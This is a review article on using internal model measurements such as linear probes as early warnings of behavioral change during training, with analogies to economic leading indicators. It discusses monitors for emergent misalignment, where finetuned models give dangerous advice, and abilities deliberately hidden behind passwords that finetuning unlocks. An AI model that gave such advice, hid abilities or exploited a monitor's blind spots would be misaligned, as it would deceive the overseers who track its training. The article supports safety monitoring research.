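# Internal model measurements as early warnings of behavioral change during training

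## What an early warning from inside a model would be

An internal early warning is a measurement from inside a neural network that changes during training before the network's behavior does. Researchers want to detect a new ability or harmful tendency as it forms, while the model's answers still look the same. This would give a developer time to run extra tests, save a copy of the model or stop the run. It is still an open empirical question whether any measurement reliably gives enough notice. Economists have long faced a similar question in their search for statistics that change direction before the business cycle does.

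### Training, checkpoints and probes

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. At each training step, a program runs the network on a small batch of examples, computes the loss (a measure of how far the predictions are from the right ones), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A run can last a hundred steps or well over a hundred thousand. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that researchers can later examine the model as it was at that step.

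Researchers can examine a checkpoint with a behavioral evaluation, in which they ask the model questions and grade its answers. They can also look at what the network computes while producing an answer. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect some property from the activations. It multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the products and compares the sum with a cutoff. Training the probe does not change the network's weights.

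In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) used probes of this sort on six small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The models learned eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting and multiplication. For each task and checkpoint, Billa collected the final layer's activations at the answer's position on 200 examples. Billa then trained a probe on four fifths of the examples to predict the correct next token (the unit of text a model reads and writes) and tested it on the rest. At checkpoints where a model could not yet do a task, the probe could already extract the right answer.

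With invented numbers, such a record might look like this:

| Training step | Probe accuracy | Model's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11% | 2% |
| 2,000 | 34% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 61% | 3% |
| 4,000 | 78% | 4% |
| 5,000 | 84% | 57% |
| 6,000 | 86% | 81% |
| 7,000 | 87% | 88% |

The test scores show no sign of change up to step 4,000. Billa dates a capability from the first step where accuracy reaches 50% and stays there for three checkpoints in a row, which here is step 5,000. An alarm that goes off when the probe passes 50% would do so at step 3,000, 2,000 steps earlier.

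*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) describes a real case of this kind. An internal measurement other than a linear probe reached 93.25, above a bound of 89.5 that the experimenters had fixed in advance, when the model's accuracy on new two-step questions was 2.5%. A steady probe score also doesn't guarantee that behavior will stay the same. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), a model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% over a training run while a probe for errors in its reasoning scored about the same at all 13 checkpoints.

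A rising probe score shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) argues that internal representations become readable before they have any causal effect on the output. That delay would give a warning its lead time, although a readable representation may never come to affect the output. The paper also notes the older concern that a probe's accuracy partly reflects the capacity of the probe itself.

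### Three changes to warn of

Much of the evidence concerns three changes in behavior. The oldest test case is grokking, in which a network generalizes late and suddenly. For example, a network trained on part of the table for addition modulo a prime number soon gets its training examples right, apparently by memorizing them, but keeps failing on the rest of the table. Much later, sometimes after many times as many steps, its accuracy on the unseen examples rises sharply. Grokking is convenient to study because it occurs in small networks and experimenters can change when it happens. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) analyzes 466 runs, including some in which interventions shifted the time of generalization by a factor of up to about 100.

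Induction heads are an example closer to language models. An attention head is a transformer component that carries information from earlier positions in a text to the current one, and an induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Vera Lindqvist" appeared earlier in a text and the latest word is "Vera", the head raises the odds that "Lindqvist" comes next. It usually relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which tags each position with the token just before it. The induction head then finds a position whose tag matches the current token and copies the token there. Since the copying depends on the tags, the previous-token head is a natural candidate for a precursor.

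Howe looked for this order of events in Pythia, a public family of language models with saved checkpoints. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, the previous-token score was already 0.37, about ten times its starting level. But when a random sequence appeared twice, the models still predicted the second copy only 0.022 nats better than the first (a nat is a logarithmic unit of prediction error). One public checkpoint later, the difference was 9.7 nats.

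Emergent misalignment is the change that clearly matters for safety. Developers often finetune a finished model, which means training it further on a small specialized dataset. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that narrow finetuning, such as on computer code with deliberate security holes, can make a model give dangerous advice in unrelated conversations. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, followed this shift through dozens of finetuning runs on four open models. GPT-4o, another language model, graded the answers at every checkpoint, and the researchers called a checkpoint dangerous when more than 6% of the answers GPT-4o could score were misaligned.

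Nghiem and colleagues say they look inside the model because grading on that scale is expensive. Their internal measurement needs only the activations on 115 neutral prompts, with no answers to generate or grade, although calibrating it first requires a set of graded runs. Because evaluations are expensive, teams run them seldom, and a model can change a lot between them. In Pythia, the whole jump in copying happened between two neighboring public checkpoints. A team that finds an unwanted change only at the end of a run may have to return to an old checkpoint, repair the data and repeat the later training. Engineers listen for faint stress waves in a reactor vessel for a similar reason, long before any crack is visible.

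### Where leading indicators come from

In the late summer of 1937, the US economy was falling into a steep recession after four years of recovery. According to *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators* (Moore, 1979), Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau Jr. asked the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organization, which statistics would best show when the slump was about to end. Wesley Mitchell, its director of research, and Arthur Burns had a list ready in six weeks. The list appeared in May 1938. The recovery began in June, and the leading series on the list showed the first signs of it.

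Mitchell and Burns (1938), in *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*, first dated the revivals. Using trade press reports and the statistics they had, they chose a reference month for each revival, around which the upturns in different activities clustered. They then compared the turns in 487 monthly or quarterly series with those months and kept 71 whose timing had been reasonably consistent. A series generally counted as a leader if it had turned before the reference month in at least two thirds of the revivals it covered.

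Mitchell and Burns also described the indicator they would have liked to find. It would have a record of half a century or more and lead every revival by the same interval, "say three months, or better, six months". It would move smoothly, so that each change of direction was meaningful, and there would be good reason to expect it to keep behaving as it had in the past. No series came close to meeting all these criteria. The leads varied from cycle to cycle, and every long series that usually led had lagged at least once. Railroad purchases had once led strongly but had stopped leading altogether. They therefore declined to call their list a "forecasting" machine, and advised readers to watch many series together.

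The 1938 bulletin covered only upturns. In 1950 Moore published a list that also covered downturns and sorted 21 series into three groups: eight leading, eight roughly coincident and five lagging. The Conference Board, a not-for-profit business research group, still uses these three groups in the indexes it publishes every month. The components below come from its *US Business Cycle Indicators* (2026).

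| Index | When it usually turns | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | Before the economy as a whole | Weekly hours in manufacturing; new claims for unemployment insurance; new orders for consumer goods and materials; new orders for capital goods, without defense and aircraft; a survey index of new orders; building permits for private housing; stock prices (S&P 500); a credit index; the gap between the ten-year Treasury rate and the federal funds rate; consumers' expectations for business conditions |
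| Coincident | At about the same time | Payroll employment; personal income less transfer payments; industrial production; manufacturing and trade sales |
| Lagging | After it | Inventories relative to sales; average duration of unemployment; consumer installment credit relative to income; business loans; the prime rate; unit labor costs in manufacturing; consumer prices for services |

The Conference Board scales the components of its leading index so that a volatile one cannot dominate the index. According to its *Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the US Fell Slightly in January* (2026), the index anticipates turning points by around seven months. It has also pointed to recessions that did not come, such as the one Ozyildirim (2022) expected around the end of 2022 in *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession*.

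Some of these series have an obvious reason to lead. Orders placed today become output later, as Mitchell and Burns pointed out, and a building permit comes before the building. In much the same way, the previous-token head comes before the induction head. Other series are included mainly because of their record, which can be short. In 1938, average hours worked had data for only three cycles, while pig iron production had fifteen. Economists are limited to the recessions that have happened, but people who study training can repeat a run with different random seeds as often as the budget allows, and they can build runs in which the event cannot happen.

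### The question in testable form

To count as an early warning, an internal measurement has to change enough training steps before a behavioral event for someone to act on it. It has to do this on training runs that were not used to find it, because a model offers thousands of candidate measurements, and in a finished run one of them will usually have changed before the event. Moore asked the same of economic indicators, which he wanted tested on data "not used at the time the method was devised". The measurement also must not give a warning on negative runs, in which the event never happens.

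Finally, an early warning has to outperform simpler measurements that take little extra compute. Training loss takes none, because the training program already computes it. In 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed, Howe found that the previous-token signal ranked the runs almost perfectly by when they formed induction heads. A training-loss threshold, chosen in hindsight to perform as well as possible, ranked them equally well. But the internal signal crossed its threshold a median of 975 steps before the heads formed, compared with only 50 for the loss. In economists' terms, the loss was close to a coincident indicator, and comparing only the rankings would have missed this difference.

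Error rates need more care than they usually get, because "how often is the alarm wrong?" can mean several things. The main test by Nghiem and colleagues covered 468 checkpoints from 36 finetuning runs that they had kept out of the calibration:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous checkpoints | 213 | 4 | 217 |
| Safe checkpoints | 5 | 246 | 251 |

The false negative rate is the share of dangerous checkpoints that the monitor missed, which was 4 of 217, or 1.8%. The false positive rate is the share of safe checkpoints that it flagged, which was 5 of 251, or 2.0%. A monitor that used only the training loss missed 47.0% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 15.9% of the safe ones.

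Both rates depend on the cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more dangerous checkpoints but also flags more safe ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance over all cutoffs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For instance, the error probe in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* had an AUROC of 0.498 at the start of the network, where there was nothing for it to detect, and 0.833 in the middle layers. The misalignment monitor reached 0.989, compared with 0.763 for training loss.

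None of these figures measures lead time. In the 24 runs that turned dangerous, the same monitor fired before the change in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with measurements only every ten steps. All five false positives came from runs that later turned dangerous, so they count as errors in the table but would have been useful alarms to someone watching the run. The false-alarm rate, the share of non-dangerous runs in which the alarm goes off at least once, is more relevant for a warning system. Here it was zero, though on only 12 runs.

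*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) found an even wider gap in the related problem of monitoring a model while it generates text. One detector had an AUROC of 0.9998 but scored 0.158 on a measure of advance warning.

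## Dating the behavioral change

A lead is the gap between the training step at which an alarm goes off and the step at which the behavior changes. The alarm's rule determines when it goes off. The date of the behavioral change depends on how a team scores the answers, what level it counts as a change, how many answers it grades, how often it saves a checkpoint, and how hard it tries to elicit the behavior. These choices can shift that date, and therefore the measured lead, by thousands of steps within a single run.

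### How economists date a recession

Economists rely on a committee of academics at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) to date US recessions. Since 1978 it has picked the months in which the economy peaked and bottomed out. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. An extreme reading on one of these criteria can make up for a weak one on another, so the committee counted the 2020 recession, which lasted only two months but was very deep and widespread. The committee doesn't use the popular rule of two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, because that rule would count two very small declines as a recession and would have missed the 2001 recession.

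On December 1, 2008, the NBER's dating committee announced that the US economy had peaked in December 2007. According to *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008), payroll employment and real income both peaked that month. But employment in the household survey peaked in November 2007, industrial production in January 2008, and manufacturing and trade sales in June 2008. GDP did not clearly indicate a peak date. An indicator that turned in October 2007 would lead the committee's date by two months and the sales peak by eight.

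The committee took between 4 and 21 months to date the twelve turning points from 1980 to 2020, so the delay of a year was not unusual. It waits until it has no doubt about the turn and the agencies have revised their data. The delay does no harm when economists assess how well an indicator performed in the past. Similarly, a team can use a whole training run to date an event, as long as the alarm uses only the measurements available when it went off.

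The committee has no fixed formula for dating turning points, and it may not need one for twelve of them in forty years. Someone comparing hundreds of training runs needs a fixed formula for dating the behavioral change, because without one it would be easy to settle doubtful cases in favor of the internal signal.

### All-or-nothing scores

In the early 2020s, researchers reported that language models gained some abilities abruptly as they grew larger. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the abruptness came mainly from the scoring. Many tests use exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, it gets a whole answer of *L* tokens right with probability *p* to the power *L*. Tokens aren't really independent, but the formula reproduced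 the general shape of the reported jumps.

Here is an invented example with ten-token answers:

| Training step | Per-token accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4,000 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5,000 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 6,000 | 95% | 59.9% |
| 7,000 | 98% | 81.7% |

If the behavioral change is defined as the first checkpoint to score at least 50%, it occurs at step 1,000 by per-token accuracy and at step 6,000 by exact match. A probe that crosses its own threshold at step 3,000 is therefore 2,000 steps late by the first metric and 3,000 steps early by the second. The model improves gradually, but exact match reaches 50% only when per-token accuracy reaches 93.3%, so most of the gain in per-token accuracy comes before exact match rises much.

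Longer answers increase the delay. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) analyzes this effect for answers with several fields. If the error on each field falls in inverse proportion to some measure of scale, an answer with ten fields passes a high threshold at roughly ten times the scale that a single field needs.

Schaeffer and his coauthors tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers and changed only the score, from exact match to the number of wrong tokens. The jumps turned into smooth improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities other researchers had labeled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. They compared finished models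 of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints from one run.

But scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave to the correct option. Performance still began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models that differed only in their random seed to add numbers, and their results formed separate clusters even under a continuous score.

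Even when a jump comes from the scoring, the smoother score may not give the right date for the change. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong character may not run, so exact match probably defines the event better for abilities like these. In Billa's small transformers, the log-probability of the right answer crossed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy crossed 50%. At that earlier point, the models still got at most about 15% of answers right. The smoother score is then itself an early warning, and it doesn't require access to activations. In the table above, it gives 5,000 steps of warning. Anyone who reports that a probe changes before exact match does should also report when the per-token score moved.

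### The level that counts as a change

A threshold can be absolute, such as 50% accuracy, or relative, such as half of the run's best accuracy. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 91 simple tasks in models from four families. With an absolute threshold of 80%, the models learned the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models (1 means an identical order). Agreement was substantially lower with relative thresholds.

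Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds depend too much on each model's best score. If the threshold is half of the maximum, a model that peaks at 96% on a task has acquired it at 48%, but a model that peaks at 6% has acquired it at 3%, even though it can never do the task. Researchers also can't apply a relative threshold during a run, because it requires the final maximum. A single outlier can change that maximum, which is why Howe abandoned a half-of-maximum rule after it failed twice.

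The next choice is whether one crossing of the threshold is enough to date a change. Suppose the true share of misaligned answers stays at 4% during a finetuning run, and a team uses Nghiem and colleagues' danger threshold of more than 6%. If the team grades 100 answers at each checkpoint, it will see seven or more misaligned ones about 11% of the time by chance. Over 20 checkpoints, the chance of at least one such crossing is about 89%. A rule based on the first crossing would therefore date a change in most such runs, even though the model's behavior never changed. Requiring three crossings in a row reduces the chance of this error to about 2%.

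When a rule requires three checkpoints in a row, as Billa's does, the team learns of the event two checkpoints after its date. Billa also repeated the analysis with thresholds from 30% to 70% and with windows of three, five and ten checkpoints, and reports that the internal change still came first on the hard tasks. This check takes very little extra work because it needs no new training or grading.

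### Rare behaviors and small samples

Harmful behaviors are often rare when they first appear. If 1% of a model's answers are bad and a team grades 100 answers, the chance of seeing no bad answer is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 300 answers, it is still about 5%.

Such misses make the event look late, and this is enough to produce a lead where there is none. Imagine that a model gives no bad answers until step 2,000, when the true rate jumps to 1% and stays there. An internal signal jumps at exactly the same step. Because the signal is an average over many prompts, it has little noise, and the team sees the change at once. The team evaluates the model every 500 steps, including at step 2,000. The true lead is zero, but these are the leads it would measure on average:

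| Answers graded at each checkpoint | Chance of seeing no bad answer | Apparent lead if one checkpoint with a bad answer is enough | Apparent lead if the rule needs three such checkpoints in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 290 steps | 2,500 steps |
| 300 | 5% | 26 steps | 160 steps |
| 500 | 0.7% | 3 steps | 20 steps |

The figure of 2,500 steps is so large because a single unlucky sample breaks the sequence and restarts the count. So when the sample is small, the rule that protects against false events also delays the detection of real ones. Any smooth internal measurement would seem to give the same early warning here, even if it were unrelated to the behavior.

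Grading more answers makes the measured rate more precise. Schaeffer and his coauthors made a similar point about accuracy, whose resolution is one divided by the number of test questions. When they generated more arithmetic questions, even the GPT-3 models that had seemed unable to do the task scored above chance. For a threshold of 6%, 100 answers give a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, too coarse to separate 4% from 8% reliably, while 1,000 answers give a standard error of 0.75 points. A team that can't grade that many at every checkpoint can save the checkpoints, use small samples to find roughly where the change happened, and then grade more answers on both sides of it.

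### Gaps between checkpoints

Even with perfect grading, a behavioral change can only be dated to the interval between two checkpoints. If a model fails at step 4,000 and succeeds at step 5,000, the change came somewhere in between. Researchers usually record step 5,000, which is up to 1,000 steps late. The time of an alarm is known exactly, because it can't go off until someone takes the measurement. If it went off at step 3,000, the recorded lead is 2,000 steps, but the actual lead was between 1,000 and 2,000.

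The uncertainty is larger for a scientist who wants to know which change came first inside the model. The internal change also happened before the checkpoint where it first appeared, here between steps 2,000 and 3,000, so the true interval between the two changes could be anything from 1,000 to 3,000 steps. If both changes first appear at the same checkpoint, their order is unknown.

Many training runs save checkpoints at uneven intervals. Billa saved one every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 steps up to step 50,000, and every 2,000 steps after that. The date for one model learning to multiply two-digit numbers, step 56,000, could therefore be almost 2,000 steps late, while the dates for easier tasks are accurate to within 100 steps. Checkpoints for public models are much further apart. Liu and colleagues used about 20 per model, spread over as much as a trillion tokens of training.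 In OLMo-2, a public model family from the Allen Institute for AI, Howe found that the previous-token head was present after 1 billion tokens, but the model could not yet copy. It could copy at the next checkpoint in the comparison, after 21 billion tokens. The head appeared before the copying ability, but the lead time could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 20 billion tokens.

A team that controls its own training can rerun it from the last checkpoint before the behavioral change and save more often, if it can reproduce the order of the data. Researchers who study public checkpoints have to report the gap between checkpoints along with the warning's lead time.

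### What a model can do and what it does

So far the event has been a change in a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, but a model may have an ability that those prompts don't bring out. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) showed in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* how long a model can have an ability before such prompts reveal it. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. Each request was a set of numbers specifying the color and size.

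With ordinary requests, some of the five runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and the others never learned the task. Park and colleagues then tried two other methods on the same checkpoints: adding or subtracting the component for a concept such as "blue" inside the network, and exaggerating the color in the request, which they call overprompting. Both methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000.

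In the successful runs, an internal signal that changed at step 6,000 would come 2,000 steps before the change in ordinary behavior. It would come no earlier than overprompting reveals the ability. In the other runs, it would look like a false alarm, even though the model had the ability. Park and colleagues found a starker case with photographs of celebrities. After 2 million steps, their model still couldn't produce a woman with a hat when prompted normally, but it could when they intervened on its activations. These are small image models with simple, hand-picked concepts, and it is unclear how often language models have gaps this large.

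For language models, finetuning is one way to look for an ability that prompting misses. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model family, on four benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school math problems). They compared scores by training loss instead of training step, and fitted a line that stays flat at chance and then bends upward. The event is the bend, so it comes at the start of the improvement, earlier than a 50% threshold would put it. Because the fit uses all the checkpoints, the event's position depends less on any single noisy score.

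Finetuned checkpoints reached the bend at a higher loss, and so earlier in training, than checkpoints that were only given a few examples in the prompt. More finetuning data moved the bend earlier still. Snell and colleagues fitted a curve to this shift using only models with 3 billion parameters. To predict when larger models would begin to improve without finetuning, they extended the curve back to the small number of examples that fit in a prompt. The predictions worked up to 4.3 times the training compute in advance on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only about twice on the other two benchmarks.

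Finetuning can give an early warning based only on behavior, so internal signals should be compared against it. It is less clear that finetuning gives the true date of an ability. Snell and colleagues don't know whether it brings out something the model already has or speeds up a change that was still to come. The date also depends on the amount of finetuning data, so finetuning doesn't give a single date.

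Later papers argue for testing beyond ordinary prompts but don't settle how much testing is enough. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, points out that failing to bring out an ability by hand doesn't show that the model lacks it, and proposes having an optimizer search for the prompt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests matching the effort that a motivated bad actor would make, but concedes that further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of effort is an open question. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) recounts findings that a little finetuning unlocked deliberately hidden abilities that a model otherwise showed only when given a password, and that a few finetuning steps restored what developers had tried to make a model unlearn.

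The same paper finds that, for behaviors a model can produce but usually doesn't, detection depends critically on the fraction of the weights that finetuning may change. Emergent misalignment is one such behavior. Almost any capable model can write dangerous advice if someone trains it to, so a test that finetunes the model on bad answers could create the behavior it is meant to detect. The model's responses to ordinary questions are therefore the relevant evidence. For a dangerous ability, such as writing malware, the date under strong elicitation matters more, because a determined user will make the effort to elicit it. For an ability, it is best to report the dates under both ordinary questions and strong elicitation, with the elicitation method and its budget fixed in advance.

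### A specification for one event

A team could use the settings below to date emergent misalignment during finetuning. All the numbers except the 6% threshold are illustrative. To date an ability instead, the team would replace the score and add a second date, measured with a fixed amount of elicitation.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Prompts | A fixed, published list of everyday questions, with no added instructions and the same sampling settings throughout |
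| Score | The share of scorable answers that one named version of a grading model marks as misaligned |
| Sample | 1,000 scorable answers at every checkpoint |
| Threshold | More than 6%, in every run |
| Persistence | Three checkpoints in a row above the threshold |
| Spacing | One checkpoint every ten training steps |
| Date | The first of the three checkpoints, reported together with the checkpoint before it |
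| No event | "None by step *N*" if the run ends without three in a row; "undecided" if it ends during a possible sequence |
| Sensitivity | The same dating repeated at 4% and 8% |
| Blinding | Whoever dates the event has not seen the internal signal |

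## Choosing what to measure inside the model

Once a team has a rule for dating the behavioral change, it has to choose an internal measurement to track. Some measurements detect one specific property, such as the answer to a sum. Others detect that the network is reorganizing without showing what it is learning. A targeted measurement is easier to interpret, but it can only warn of changes the team thought to look for.

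### Linear probes

A linear probe takes little compute to fit, since it needs only one pass through the network for each of a few hundred labeled examples. Collecting the labels often takes more effort. The score is also easy to interpret because it measures how well the probe can predict a chosen property from one layer's activations.

A team can fit a probe once and apply it unchanged to later checkpoints (a frozen probe), or fit a new one for each checkpoint (a refitted probe). *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compared the two on a memory test. The prompt pairs several names with tasks, then asks which task belongs to one of the names. While a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model went through reinforcement learning (training by reward), the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, but the refitted probe's fell only to 79.2%.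 About half of the frozen probe's decline therefore came from the model encoding the information differently, in a form that a new probe could still read.

A frozen probe can quickly stop working as the model changes during training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model that was still training fell to near chance within another 1,500 steps. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found a similar decline after finetuning, and retraining the probes restored most of their performance. Finetuning aimed at privacy did the most damage to the probes for private information, so a frozen probe may be least reliable for the property that training is changing.

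Some other frozen probes have stayed accurate. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship transferred between base models and their finished versions with little loss, as long as they used activations from the text itself. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict how well a model will do on benchmark questions. One type, fitted at step 200,000, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint, while another dropped from 0.67 to 0.56. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the directions that encode features keep drifting after the features' meanings have settled, but eventually stabilize. A frozen probe is therefore riskier early in training. When its score changes at a checkpoint, refitting the probe on that checkpoint shows whether the information changed or only its encoding.

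Refitting works less well for a harmful behavior that hasn't appeared yet, because the model has produced no examples of it to label. The team has to take examples from other texts or from an earlier run that went wrong. For this reason, the team freezes trait directions, which represent tendencies such as malice.

### Information that the model does not use

A probe can sometimes identify the right answer much more reliably than the model's own outputs do. In *Lagged Coupling*, probes identified the target answer almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.990) in all six sizes of Pythia at step 1,000, the first checkpoint tested. The largest model's own answer scores started at 0.524, close to guessing, and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint, step 143,000. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the scores leveled off near 0.71.

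The paper treats this result as evidence for using probes as early-warning sensors. But an alarm based on these probes would go off at step 1,000 in every model, including the one that never became good at the task. The probe measurement is already at its maximum by then, so it can't indicate whether or when the behavior will change.

Researchers can change a model's activations to test whether the information in them affects the output. *Lagged Coupling* added the probe's direction to the activations, and in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was no larger than that of random directions. Ravulapalli and Chadha had more success on their memory task, where they pushed the activations of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model toward the answer the probe had found. This corrected 3 of 324 wrong answers at step 1,000, 56 of 298 at step 8,000 and 174 of 271 at step 143,000.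 Random pushes of the same size corrected 5, 12 and 21. The response to such a push may be a better warning signal than the probe's score, because it was still growing while the behavior was growing. But part of this growth may come from better probes, because when the researchers supplied the right answer themselves, the push already corrected 239 of 298 errors at step 8,000.

A popular shortcut is to delete the probe's direction and see whether the model gets worse. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) showed that the information remains after this deletion, since a newly fitted probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. If a network stores the same answer in two places, deleting one copy leaves the other for a new probe to find. Jiang instead removed one direction after another until no linear probe could beat chance. This reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71%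 and 89% in relative terms, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. The full procedure needs many refits per checkpoint, so a team would probably use it to validate a signal rather than to monitor a run.

Even when a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, the model's output scores may contain the same information as the probe. In an example from Ravulapalli and Chadha, the right answer is A half the time and B half the time. The model always gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. It therefore always answers A, but B's score still shows which answer is right.

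They checked this on the 1.4-billion-parameter model by fitting one decoder to the final activations and another to the answer scores. They detected no advantage for the activations on the errors at the last checkpoint. When the model answered wrongly, the median gap between the top score and the correct answer's score also fell, from 2.9 at step 1,000 to 1.6 at the end. Any probe proposed as a warning should be compared with a decoder fitted to the answer scores.

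### Controls for a probe

A probe can also score well because the probe itself has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters. They trained probes to identify the part of speech of each word from a language model's activations. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same probes on those. A language model has no reason to encode random tags, so a probe has to memorize them. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

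| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The neural network did slightly better than linear probes on the real tags, but it could memorize almost any set of tags. This is a good reason to use linear probes, although their 71.2% accuracy on random tags shows that they memorize a lot too.

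*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task looks little like real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in a real sentence, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so a probe does best by memorizing each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a random network. The control score therefore depends partly on the activations, so selectivity doesn't cleanly separate the probe's contribution from the model's.

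Anyone monitoring a training run can use the untrained network, the checkpoint at step 0, as another baseline. This baseline matters most for tasks with few possible answers. When Billa's models were tested on whether one number was less than, equal to or greater than another, probes scored high even with random weights, so only the gain over step 0 can count as a sign of learning.

Billa's results also show why the probe and the model need the same scoring rule. At the last checkpoint before the smallest model learned to add two-digit numbers, the probe got 75% of individual tokens right, and the model got 43% of whole sums right. A probe that got each digit of a three-digit sum right 75% of the time, independently, would get the whole sum right 42% of the time, so these scores don't show that the probe was ahead. For copying five digits, the gap looks real, because the same calculation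 gives the probe 35% and the model scored 0%.

*Excess Separability* (2026) adds a control for superficial differences between the two sets of examples. For example, if the harmful prompts are longer than the harmless ones, a probe may detect length rather than harmfulness. The control is to train the strongest possible classifier on surface features alone and count only how far the probe outperforms it.

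A flat score also needs to be checked, because a broken probe would produce one too. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* used the same procedure to tell early checkpoints from late ones. The procedure detected a change at the output but none at the reasoning steps, so the flat error signal is more likely to be genuine.

### Measures built from a known mechanism

Early work on hidden progress gave researchers their first clear evidence that a network can improve steadily while its loss stays flat. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on inputs of, for example, 50 random bits. The networks had to predict whether the number of ones among three secret bits was odd or even. A guess based on only two of the three is right half the time, the same as chance, so the error stayed near 50% for most of training and then fell sharply.

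Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that the secret bits leave a slight trace in the gradient, and that training amplifies this trace from the start. Training was therefore not a blind search, although it looked like one. A blind search would sometimes have succeeded early by luck, and none of a million trials did. For one idealized network, Barak and colleagues also proved that the error stays at or above 49% for nearly all of the time before success.

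Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found such hidden progress by reverse-engineering a trained network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs as training data, and it grokked after around 10,000 passes through that data.

The finished network treated numbers as positions on a circle. It turned *a* and *b* into angles, added the angles, and gave each possible answer *c* a score based on the cosine of *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), where *w* is a frequency. The cosine is largest when *c* equals *a* + *b* modulo 113. The network did this at five frequencies at once and added the results, which made the right answer stand out more clearly from its neighbors. Nanda and colleagues called these five the key frequencies and used them to define two measures:

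- **Restricted loss:** Delete every frequency except the five key ones, then compute the loss. Only the general method remains, so this loss falls as the method improves, even while memorized answers still interfere with it.
- **Excluded loss:** Delete the five key frequencies, then compute the loss on the training examples. The deletion does little harm while the network relies on memorization. The loss rises as the network comes to depend on the general method.

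Both measures moved steadily before test accuracy jumped. Nanda and colleagues divided training into memorization, formation of the general method, and a cleanup in which weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed the memorized answers. Accuracy jumped during the cleanup, after the general method had formed.

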